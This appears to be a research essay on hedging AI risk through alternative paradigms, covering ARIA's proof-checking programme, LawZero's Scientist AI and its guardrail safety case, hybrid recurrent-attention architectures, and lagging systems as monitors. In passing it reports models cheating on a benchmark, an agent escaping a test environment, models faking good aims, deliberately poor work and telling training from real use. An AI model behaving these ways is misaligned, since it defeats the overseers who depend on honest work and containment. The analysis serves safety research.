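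The move to software also avoids much of Dickson's objection. A model of a program can be nearly perfect, unlike a model of a city or a human body, because a computer's instructions have exact definitions. This makes guarantees easier to establish for software. ARIA says it wanted quicker feedback and an earlier effect, and doesn't present the change as a concession to its critics.

### Good management or a lost hedge?

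Stopping the competition is easy to defend as a decision about £18 million. The winner would have started in early 2026 and finished by the end of 2027, with a budget far below the cost of developing one leading model. It would probably have spent much of that time teaching models skills that their developers were about to add anyway. ARIA changed its mind before it signed a contract, whereas DARPA kept its vehicle project going for years after the technology had fallen behind the plan. A proof checker works with any model, so the tools would still be useful if another paradigm overtook the current one.

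The case against the decision is that ARIA based it on how capable mainstream models were becoming, not on whether they could be trusted. Faster progress reduced the need for a specialist team to write proofs, but it also made a hedge more urgent in case mainstream models turned out to be misaligned. ARIA acknowledges in its new thesis that the benefit from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and it lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

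However, the cancelled team would have been a weaker hedge than this criticism suggests. Its models would have been tuned copies of mainstream ones, so they would probably have inherited any wrong aims the originals had. Even with a sound proof checker, a model with wrong aims could do poor work on purpose or help write a specification that permits too much. The new programme has the same weakness. ARIA mainly lost an independent institution with its own experts and strict security, which could have kept working on gatekeepers if AI companies had no interest in them.

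Dropping the trials in energy and similar areas was probably the bigger loss. They would have tested whether anyone could write a useful safety specification for AI that acts in the physical world, and mainstream developers may have little reason to run that test themselves. ARIA still hopes to return to such systems as its tools improve, but the programme ends in 2027.

The cybersecurity work offers a different kind of protection. A verified firewall limits what a misaligned AI system can do, whatever its architecture and whoever trained it. With fewer weak computers to take over, such a system would also be easier to contain. But a firewall doesn't make any system better aligned, or make two systems less likely to be misaligned together, and it would do nothing against a system that caused harm by persuading people or by helping someone design a virus.

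ARIA also wants AI companies to train their models with its tools. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because the code has to be right in every case the specification covers, though the specification can still be wrong. If they do, a programme that began as an alternative route to safe AI will help improve the mainstream models it was meant to guard against.

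## Is LawZero's Scientist AI a different paradigm?

Scientist AI differs from mainstream models in its training objective and its use, but not necessarily in its architecture. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, wants to train a neural network to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers. This would change the stage of training where mainstream models seem most likely to pick up wrong aims. So far, the case for it rests on a mathematical argument rather than experiments.

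### From donors to governments

LawZero began in June 2025 with about US$30 million and more than 15 researchers. At the launch, LawZero (2025) listed donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That August, a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms took the total past US$35 million. Hemmadi reports that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant, but judging by the two totals, it was probably around US$5 million or less.

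Governments have promised much more. When Ottawa first promised its support, LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was seeking, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. On 16 September 2026, at a conference in Montréal, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada from the local data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026).

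LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but it will now depend heavily on two governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented the investment as strengthening the country's sovereign AI capacity. A government with that aim might eventually prefer a competitive product to a cautious one.

### Separating "someone said it" from "it is true"

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They also argue that rewarding a model for answers people like gives it an incentive to influence those people. Their alternative starts by relabelling the training text, a step they call contextualization.

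Software would turn each piece of text into a statement that is either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. Most text would become a record that a particular source made a claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would count as facts. If a Flat Earth website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the system would learn that the website says so.

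The predictor then has to explain why people made these claims, and one possible explanation is that they are true. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that a drug works. A researcher has a 90% chance of reporting success if the drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. After one such report, the probability becomes:

P(works | report) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A second, independent report raises the probability that the drug works to 69%. If the second researcher copied the first, the probability stays at 43%. A model that only imitated the text would learn that both researchers write that the drug works.

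This is Bayesian reasoning, in which a system starts with a range of theories and gives more weight to those that explain the data better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds a preference for simpler theories. No computer could consider every theory, so a neural network approximates the result. A second component, the Explainer, suggests a few statements that might help, such as a proof outline when the question is whether a theorem is true. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses those estimates in its answer. People can read the statements to check the reasoning.

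Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. The choice of algorithm could matter a great deal. If LawZero used an ordinary language model to label the text, that model's mistakes could end up in Scientist AI's training data.

### No reward for consequences

The second part of the design is consequence invariance, which means that developers must not reward, penalise or select a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

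Suppose a forecast can start a run on a bank. If the published chance of failure is low, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If the published chance is high, frightened customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% would both be correct once published, but the average squared error would be 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.02 for the 98% forecast. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore improve its score by publishing the higher forecast and causing the collapse.

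Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of past records. Developers couldn't even choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts later proved more accurate. They could add the actual outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between the two forecasts to separate software that follows an explicit rule, such as publishing the one that leads to less harm. The system as a whole therefore still makes choices that affect the world, but people can inspect the rule behind them.

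The formal version of consequence invariance requires training to work the same way if two equally likely futures swap places. This doesn't prevent all steering by the predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a predictor's answers can nudge a number that drifts left or right. A predictor that met the condition couldn't steer the number towards a target on one side, but it could steer it towards the middle, because swapping left and right doesn't move the middle. Bengio and colleagues also say the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

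### Blocking harmful actions

The predictor can act as a guardrail by estimating how much an answer, or another AI system's proposed action, would raise the risk of some harm H that people have defined in advance:

increase in risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The guardrail blocks the answer if the increase in the logit reaches a set threshold. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the logit would rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

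Small increases in risk can add up. With a threshold of 0.1 on a natural-log scale, the guardrail would allow 100 actions that each raised the risk by 0.05. If the increases added together, the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the total stays acceptable when the guardrail uses ideal probabilities. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which would be wrong for a storm warning, for example.

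### What the safety case proves

A system trained this way could still become dangerous by accident. The paper's main argument, published in July 2026, is that this is very unlikely. To cause the kinds of harm it considers, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in many answers that fit together, or be wrong by a very large amount. Few possible predictors make exactly those mistakes, and training gives no reward for making them. The theorem puts this as:

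P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from the assumption that C is limited. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. To suggest how small R might be, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that could cause serious harm only if its guardrail made 10,000 separate mistakes. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

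The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the history of N-version programming is a good reason not to. A single tendency, such as trusting one kind of chatbot too much, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If even one predictor in a million had that tendency, R would be at least one in a million. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

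A simpler result doesn't require a bound on C. If more computing brings the predictor closer and closer to the ideal probabilities, and a guardrail using the ideal probabilities is good enough, the system becomes safe in the limit. This is easier to believe, but no real system has unlimited computing.

The case also leaves out several dangers:

- people who deliberately misuse the predictor, or trick it with hostile prompts;
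- agents built on top of it, and several predictors that interact;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing.

The last exclusion matters most for a hedge. The theorem measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, not by what is true. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Scientist AI will miss it, and other companies' models probably will too.

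The paper proposes experiments but reports none. One would fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and compare it with an ordinary one. Others would check whether a system keeps "X is true" separate from "people say X" across paraphrases and translations. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on ordinary Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. The models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might be able to distinguish training from real use. That possibility is a reason to look for alternatives, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

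### The same text with a different objective

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that the method requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. The technical paper likewise argues that the system could keep the predictive abilities of standard language models with the same architectures, dataset and computing. Scientist AI could therefore be a transformer.

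Scientist AI would change the objective and the form of use, two of the four layers that make up a paradigm. The architecture can stay the same, and the data would be familiar text with new labels. LawZero plans to train the system from scratch, so it wouldn't directly inherit another model's learned behaviors.

These are the right layers to change if the main danger is wrong aims, because Scientist AI would have no grader to please.

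Scientist AI is a more promising hedge against shared bad aims than against shared ignorance, because problems that come from the data are harder to avoid. Relabelling should help somewhat against poisoned text, since the system would treat a planted falsehood as something a source said rather than as a fact. But an attacker could defeat this protection by getting the software to record the falsehood as a measurement.

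### Can users turn it back into an agent?

LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and wants to build intelligence while limiting the other two. Users could easily supply those themselves. For example, someone could ask which of ten actions is most likely to make money, take that action, report the result and ask again. A few lines of code would automate this process.

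Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this. They reply that the goal would then be in code people can read, and that the guardrail would check each action. This is better than a hidden goal, but it protects people only if the user keeps the guardrail on.

The guardrail also needs a good definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", though they think an imperfect one is enough for their purposes. That may be true for reviewing occasional actions, but an agent that searches through thousands of plans is more likely to find a harmful one that the definition doesn't cover.

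LawZero nevertheless wants to build agents, partly because customers want them. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July safety case doesn't establish this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that agents are a current research direction and that the argument alone does not cover them.

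Another objection is that goals might emerge without anyone adding them. A system that is good at prediction might learn to seek more computing power, or to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues answer that training on fixed records never rewards such behaviour. This removes an important cause of unwanted goals, but their argument still relies on the unproven limit on C to rule out accidents.

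The system may also not understand "X is true" as intended. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all its data would be claims, so it might learn to treat the phrase as "experts would say X". Its designers reply that a single fact can explain many people's claims, as well as measurements and contradictions, more simply than a separate account of each claim could. This is plausible for the boiling point of water, which people can measure, but less convincing for someone's intentions, which nobody can observe directly.

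Finally, a system might know something and not reveal it. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an honest predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The later paper concedes that the network could still hold beliefs it can't express in words.

### Where Scientist AI would fail differently

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven safety techniques, including Scientist AI, across seven possible causes of failure to see which techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. The table shows their judgements for Scientist AI and two common techniques, in which people or other AI models rate a model's answers.

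| Condition | Human feedback fails? | AI feedback fails? | Scientist AI fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept higher costs or weaker performance | No | No | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Models learn early in training to fake good aims | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model bad in general | Yes | Yes | No |
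| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | No |

Human and AI feedback share five weaknesses, while Scientist AI's one clear weakness is a condition that causes no trouble for either kind of feedback. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the cases that are hard for Scientist AI differ from those that are hard for feedback, which is what a funder of paradigm diversity should hope for. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others to a more reliable one that fails alongside them.

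But these are judgements about a proposal, and several of the "No" entries assume that Scientist AI will have no goals. Dung and Mai reason that a system without goals can't fake good ones and doesn't need training in good behaviour. They also warn that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system. If it did, Scientist AI could have several of these failures at once. The entry on narrow bad behaviour also looks optimistic. Dung and Mai cite evidence that this problem comes from "evil" personas that models learn from text during pretraining, and Scientist AI would have to learn about the same personas to explain the same text.

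Scientist AI's clear weakness is what Dung and Mai call the safety tax, the added expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Bengio disagrees. Wiblin reports that he thinks the approach need not cost more and might even produce more capable systems. LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but an accurate predictor can still be less useful than an agent that carries out tasks.

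Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed than private labs to bear the tax, which is an argument for the Canadian and German funding. Public funding can pay to develop Scientist AI, but it can't make companies use it. Companies might still accept a guardrail that let them keep their own agents.

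## Why do alternative architectures end up inside mainstream models?

Mainstream developers absorb alternative architectures because they can often copy the useful part without changing much else. The best example is a kind of layer with a fixed-size memory, which researchers first promoted as a replacement for attention. About three-quarters of the layers in Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are of this kind. The rest use attention, and Moonshot trains the model in the usual stages.

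### Two kinds of memory

A language model is a stack of layers, most of which include a step that brings in information from earlier tokens. In an attention layer, every token has a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. The current token also has a query, q. The layer's output is an average of all the values so far, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

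Here d is the length of a key. The model has to store every key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. The layer also has to compare the millionth token with a million entries. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and reading a million takes about 500 billion.

A recurrent layer instead updates a memory of fixed size as each token arrives. One widely used update is the gated delta rule:

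S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

S is the memory, a matrix (grid of numbers), and multiplying it by a key recalls the value stored under that key. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying S by it leaves S unchanged. The rule first weakens the whole memory by multiplying it by α, a number between 0 and 1. It then replaces a fraction β of what the memory holds under the new key with the new value.

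Suppose a text lists people's room numbers, each key has only two numbers, and α and β are both 1, so nothing fades and new values fully replace old ones:

| Text so far ends with | Key | Memory S | Recalled for Anna | Recalled for Ben | Recalled for Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is in room 4 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | – | – |
| Ben is in room 7 | (0, 1) | (4, 7) | 4 | 7 | – |
| Carla is in room 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

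Anna's and Ben's keys are at right angles, so their entries don't interfere. But a plane has no third direction at right angles to both, so storing Carla's room corrupts the other two entries. An attention layer would have kept all three separate. Overwriting is useful when a fact changes, though. If Anna moves to room 5, the delta rule replaces her old room, whereas an attention layer keeps both entries and must then compute which is current.

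Real layers can store much more. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that K3's matrices are 128 by 128, and each layer has many of them. K3 also uses Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement that replaces the single α with a separate fading rate for each part of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that this reduces to the rule above if all the rates are equal. But K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens, so the memory still has to lose most of the detail.

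*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in very small models. With 128 items to remember and a memory of 64 numbers, a purely recurrent model got 99.4% of lookups wrong. Adding one attention layer eliminated the errors. That layer also added memory, so the comparison was not equal, but the result shows why developers who want recurrent layers tend to keep some attention.

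### From rival to component

Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton University introduced in 2023, has no attention layers at all. It carries forward a state h, which it updates with each new input x:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

The model adjusts A and B to suit the input, so it can keep a name and drop a filler word. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this selectivity let Mamba match the quality of transformers. But pure recurrent models remained weak at exact lookup. One of them, xLSTM-7B, scores about 20 on RULER, a test of finding details in long texts, while the hybrids with published scores in Chen, Chen and colleagues' survey score between 84 and 95. These models differ in size and training, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

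Developers responded by mixing the two kinds of layer. The chipmaker NVIDIA uses Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, in its Nemotron 3 models. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses the gated delta rule, which comes from a separate line of research but does much the same job as Mamba-2.

| Model | Release | Parameters (weights) | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion | 20 | 7 |
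| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B version | February 2026 | 397 billion | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |

Alibaba first tried this hybrid design in a side model, Qwen3-Next, while its main models still used full attention. It moved the design into its main line with Qwen3.5, as Raschka (2026) notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. Moonshot's K3 is essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear, an experimental model that Moonshot published less than nine months earlier. NVIDIA has also scaled up its design, with the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

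The mix is also fairly consistent across developers. Chen, Chen and colleagues surveyed 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026, of which 61 were hybrids. The median hybrid used full attention in a sixth of its layers, and 57% of hybrids used it in a twelfth to a quarter of their layers. They think inference costs and the need for exact lookup are pushing the whole field towards such mixtures, but they call this a conjecture, since developers might just be choosing whatever is cheapest at acceptable quality.

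### Hybrids against full attention

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same number of parameters, trained with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. This is a cleaner test than comparing released models, which can't settle whether hybrids are better because those models also differ in data and size.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
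|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus, writing code, after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 61.0 |
| RULER, details in long texts | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Frames, another long-text test | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid won on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that it won on all of them, but their own tables contradict this. The hybrid also cut the memory that attention needs by up to 75%, as expected when only a quarter of the layers store every token, and it produced text up to six times as fast with a million-token input.

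The hybrid's advantage on long texts also depended on removing the signal that transformers usually add to attention to mark each token's position. Zhang and colleagues removed it because the recurrent layers already track order. When they left it in, the hybrid's long-text average was 51.8, slightly below full attention.

In smaller trials, the team also varied the ratio of recurrent to attention layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A 3-to-1 ratio gave 5.65, an equal split gave 5.66, and attention alone gave 5.77. At 15-to-1, perplexity rose to 5.82, so a small share of attention layers is not always enough.

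Moonshot was testing its own invention, but other groups have found much the same. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a largely clean comparison between a hybrid and a transformer, each with seven billion parameters and trained on six trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's accuracy on a general knowledge test after far fewer tokens, and after a further stage of training it was ahead in every area tested. At Meta, Bae and colleagues found that hybrids of up to three billion parameters beat both pure transformers and pure Mamba models, by up to 2.9% in accuracy.

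### The developer that went back

MiniMax, another Chinese company, built an early hybrid called MiniMax-Text-01 but returned to full attention for its M2 model in 2025. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax found a way to measure that weakness and reduced it, but Sun could not tell whether other weaknesses remained. The recurrent layers were also more sensitive to rounding errors, which caused serious problems during reinforcement learning.

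This is a good reason to distrust small trials and standard tests, including some of those in the Kimi Linear paper. It is weaker evidence against recurrent layers in general, because MiniMax had used a simpler kind, called Lightning Attention, and the comparison tables in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) concern a different shortcut, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. That shortcut made almost no difference to the score on a general knowledge test but lowered the score on one long-text task from 90 to 72.

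K3 has since shown that a hybrid can work at a far larger scale than M2. But Moonshot did not release a full-attention version of K3, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have reasoned better.

In June 2026 MiniMax moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention. A sparse layer keeps every earlier token but reads only those it selects as most relevant. MiniMax reports that on a million-token text, its M3 model needs one-twentieth as much computing per token as its predecessor. DeepSeek and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, have also adopted sparse attention. Moonshot then combined it with recurrence in K3.1 Pro, released in November, which keeps K3's 69 recurrent layers and makes the other 24 sparse.

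All this evidence comes from models whose designs are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their strongest models, which could contain recurrent layers, sparse attention or something else. Google's researchers have published recurrent hybrids, and both Google and OpenAI have released open models that limit some attention layers to nearby tokens, but a company's open models may differ from its best closed ones. Moonshot acknowledged when it launched K3 that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Kimi, 2026). The success of open hybrids therefore doesn't show what the most capable systems use.

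### Why absorption is easy

A layer receives a list of numbers for each token and passes on a list of the same length, so engineers can replace one layer type and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe their design as a "drop-in replacement" for full attention. A developer who tries it risks only one experiment, not the company's main product, as it would by adopting a whole new paradigm.

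Engineers can even convert a transformer after training it. One team replaced attention layers in a Llama model with Mamba-2 layers and trained the result to imitate the original, so the new model learned its behaviour directly from a transformer. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that the version with no attention scored 5.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and the version that kept half its attention layers scored 7.32. Sun's team, however, failed to convert some of M2's layers partway through training to attention that covers only nearby text, apparently because the model had already learned to rely on looking further back.

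Data and post-training methods carry over too. Moonshot sampled Kimi Linear's pretraining text from the collection it had used for Kimi K2, an attention-only model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also drew on K2's data, and the reinforcement learning algorithm came from the even older K1.5. This reuse made the comparison fair and saved a lot of work. It also meant the new architecture could learn whatever the earlier models had learned from that data and those rewards.

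Developers of alternative architectures are under pressure to make them resemble mainstream models, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices. The original Mamba did not make full use of this. Mamba-2 rewrote the calculation as matrix multiplications, which made training much faster. Moonshot likewise restricted the form of its delta rule so that chips could process many tokens at once. Because researchers adapted recurrent layers to chips that were already widely used, these layers did not fail as Japan's logic machines did.

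Software has been a bigger obstacle. During a long coding task, an agent sends nearly the same conversation to the server at every step, so the server saves its work on the part it has already read. With attention, it can reuse the saved entries up to any token. A recurrent memory blends everything together and is hard to rewind, so the server needs copies from earlier points. Saving a copy after every token would use up the memory that the design was meant to save, so vLLM, a popular program for running models, saves one only every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026, *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*).

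Moonshot contributed caching code to vLLM, and SGLang's *Kimi K3* describes how another such program supported the model from the day of its release. An early version of K3 also did most of the team's work optimising the low-level code that runs on the chips. If AI makes such code easier to write, software will be less of a barrier for every unusual architecture, including ones that remain separate. But the code for a new layer is also available to Moonshot's competitors. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash already uses Kimi Delta Attention, and so does *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), with the same three-to-one mix.

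### Are diffusion models next?

Diffusion language models are harder to absorb in this way, because they differ from ordinary models in how they are trained and generate text, rather than in one type of layer. Many developers speed up an ordinary model by having a small, fast component guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. MiniMax's M2 has three add-on modules for this purpose. A diffusion model could plausibly do this job instead, since it can fill in several words in parallel. But if the main model rejects every guess that doesn't fit its own predictions, the final text will be much the same as it would have produced alone, so the diffusion model would add almost no diversity.

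None of the open models in the table above generates text by diffusion, so it is too early to say that diffusion is following Mamba into mainstream models.

### What absorption does to the hedge

Suppose four developers build transformers and a fifth builds a state-space model. If the four add recurrent layers and the fifth adds attention, all five may end up with better products, but they will all be using the same broad method. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, the original five models could have been safer as a group, even if each was less reliable than the hybrid that replaced it.

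The hybrids also keep the same training data and objective, the parts of the paradigm that matter most for misalignment. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on a benchmark in nearly the same way, even though most of K3's layers are recurrent and Zhipu's GLM-5 line was built on attention. The number of cases was small, but the difference in architecture didn't prevent the similar cheating.

Absorption can even create a new shared failure mode. At least three developers now use Kimi Delta Attention, so an undiscovered flaw in that layer, such as a way for an attacker to make it forget a safety instruction, could affect all their models.

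Funders still benefit when a mainstream model adopts an alternative, because commercial use maintains the alternative's software and expertise. If attention reached a technical limit, developers could shift further towards recurrence without starting from nothing. This offers little protection, though, against graders that train every model towards the wrong aims.

The risk of absorption depends on what a funder asks for. Germany's contest asks for large gains in efficiency, and the leading companies would copy an efficient new layer. Scientist AI would be harder to copy piece by piece, because it differs from today's agents mainly in that it isn't rewarded for the consequences of its answers, and those agents depend on such rewards.

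## Can a paradigm that trails the frontier still serve as a hedge?

An alternative that mainstream developers can't absorb will probably be less capable than their systems, because those developers have far more money and computing power. One objection is that if the most capable AI systems are the dangerous ones, a safer but weaker system that nobody uses doesn't reduce the danger.

The objection holds for a system that nobody uses. But a weaker system could still check mainstream systems while they run, do jobs where proof matters more than ability, replace mainstream systems if governments halted them, or succeed them if the usual method stopped improving. How far the system trails the frontier matters much more for some of these uses than for others.

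### How fast the gap can grow

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The figures measure log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

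*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. This means the typical probability that a new model assigns to the right token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%. At the new pace, an alternative that is one year behind trails by about seven times as much in log-perplexity as it would have at the old pace.

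The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. Broader tests also show a smaller change. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold on a general index of capabilities, at different times, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Twofold is probably a better guide than sevenfold to how quickly an alternative would fall behind.

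A newcomer doesn't have to repeat all the progress that mainstream developers have made. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes, including architectures, made it 3.7 times as efficient. By these figures, a team with 2025 data but a recipe no better than the 2019 one would need 3.7 times as much computing to match a team with the 2025 recipe and data. If it also had to use 2019 data, it would need about 44 times as much. Access to modern data therefore helps a new architecture that can learn from ordinary text more than it helps a neurosymbolic system whose symbols somebody has to label.

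### A replacement after a halt

An alternative can replace mainstream AI systems only if someone stops people from using those systems, which recent pauses haven't done. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Both decisions concerned models in development, so customers had little reason to look for a different kind of AI.

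The alternative also has to be good enough for the work people need done, and ready before the halt collapses. And it must not have the flaw that caused the halt. A simple calculation combines these conditions:

value = P(switch demanded) × P(ready in time) × risk removed

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments halt mainstream systems and want a replacement. The alternative has a 40% chance of ever working well enough, and catching up takes either one year or five from the start of the halt. Companies and rival countries press for a restart, so the halt has a 50% chance of lasting through each year. If it ends with no replacement, mainstream development resumes with a 40% risk of catastrophe. If the replacement is ready before then, people use it instead and the risk is 10%.

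With a one-year catch-up, the chance of being ready in time is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, and the value is 0.2 × 0.2 × 30, or 1.2 percentage points of risk. With a five-year catch-up, the halt has to survive five years, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The table also shows what happens if the halt is sturdier:

| Chance that the halt survives each year | One-year catch-up | Five-year catch-up |
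|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.08 points |
| 80% | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |

So a five-year lag removes most of the value when the halt is fragile, and somewhat more than half when it is sturdy. Early funding is valuable mainly because it shortens the catch-up time. In the top row, cutting that time from five years to one would be worth about 1.1 points, even if nobody used the alternative before the halt.

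A replacement that is ready quickly can still remove little risk. For example, a state-space model trained against the usual graders might be ready within a year, but if the graders caused the problem, it might remove only two points of risk instead of 30. Its value would then be 0.08 points, the same as a truly safer system that takes five years.

The first number in the calculation is probably the least reliable, because governments might never halt systems that more than a billion people rely on, or might do so only after a disaster that the hedge was supposed to prevent.

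### Judging a stronger system

A paradigm that trails the frontier could be useful as a checker even if frontier development doesn't halt. Scientist AI, for example, could serve as a guardrail on the agents that companies already sell. It would need to recognise harmful actions, which is often easier than planning them. Proof checkers are the extreme case, since they can verify proofs but can't find them. But most of an agent's actions don't come with a proof, so a checker must be capable enough to judge them itself.

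Experiments suggest that a weak judge can be useful as long as the stronger system isn't working against it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a suitable training objective, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. The imperfect labels were enough to bring out many of the relevant abilities GPT-4 already had.

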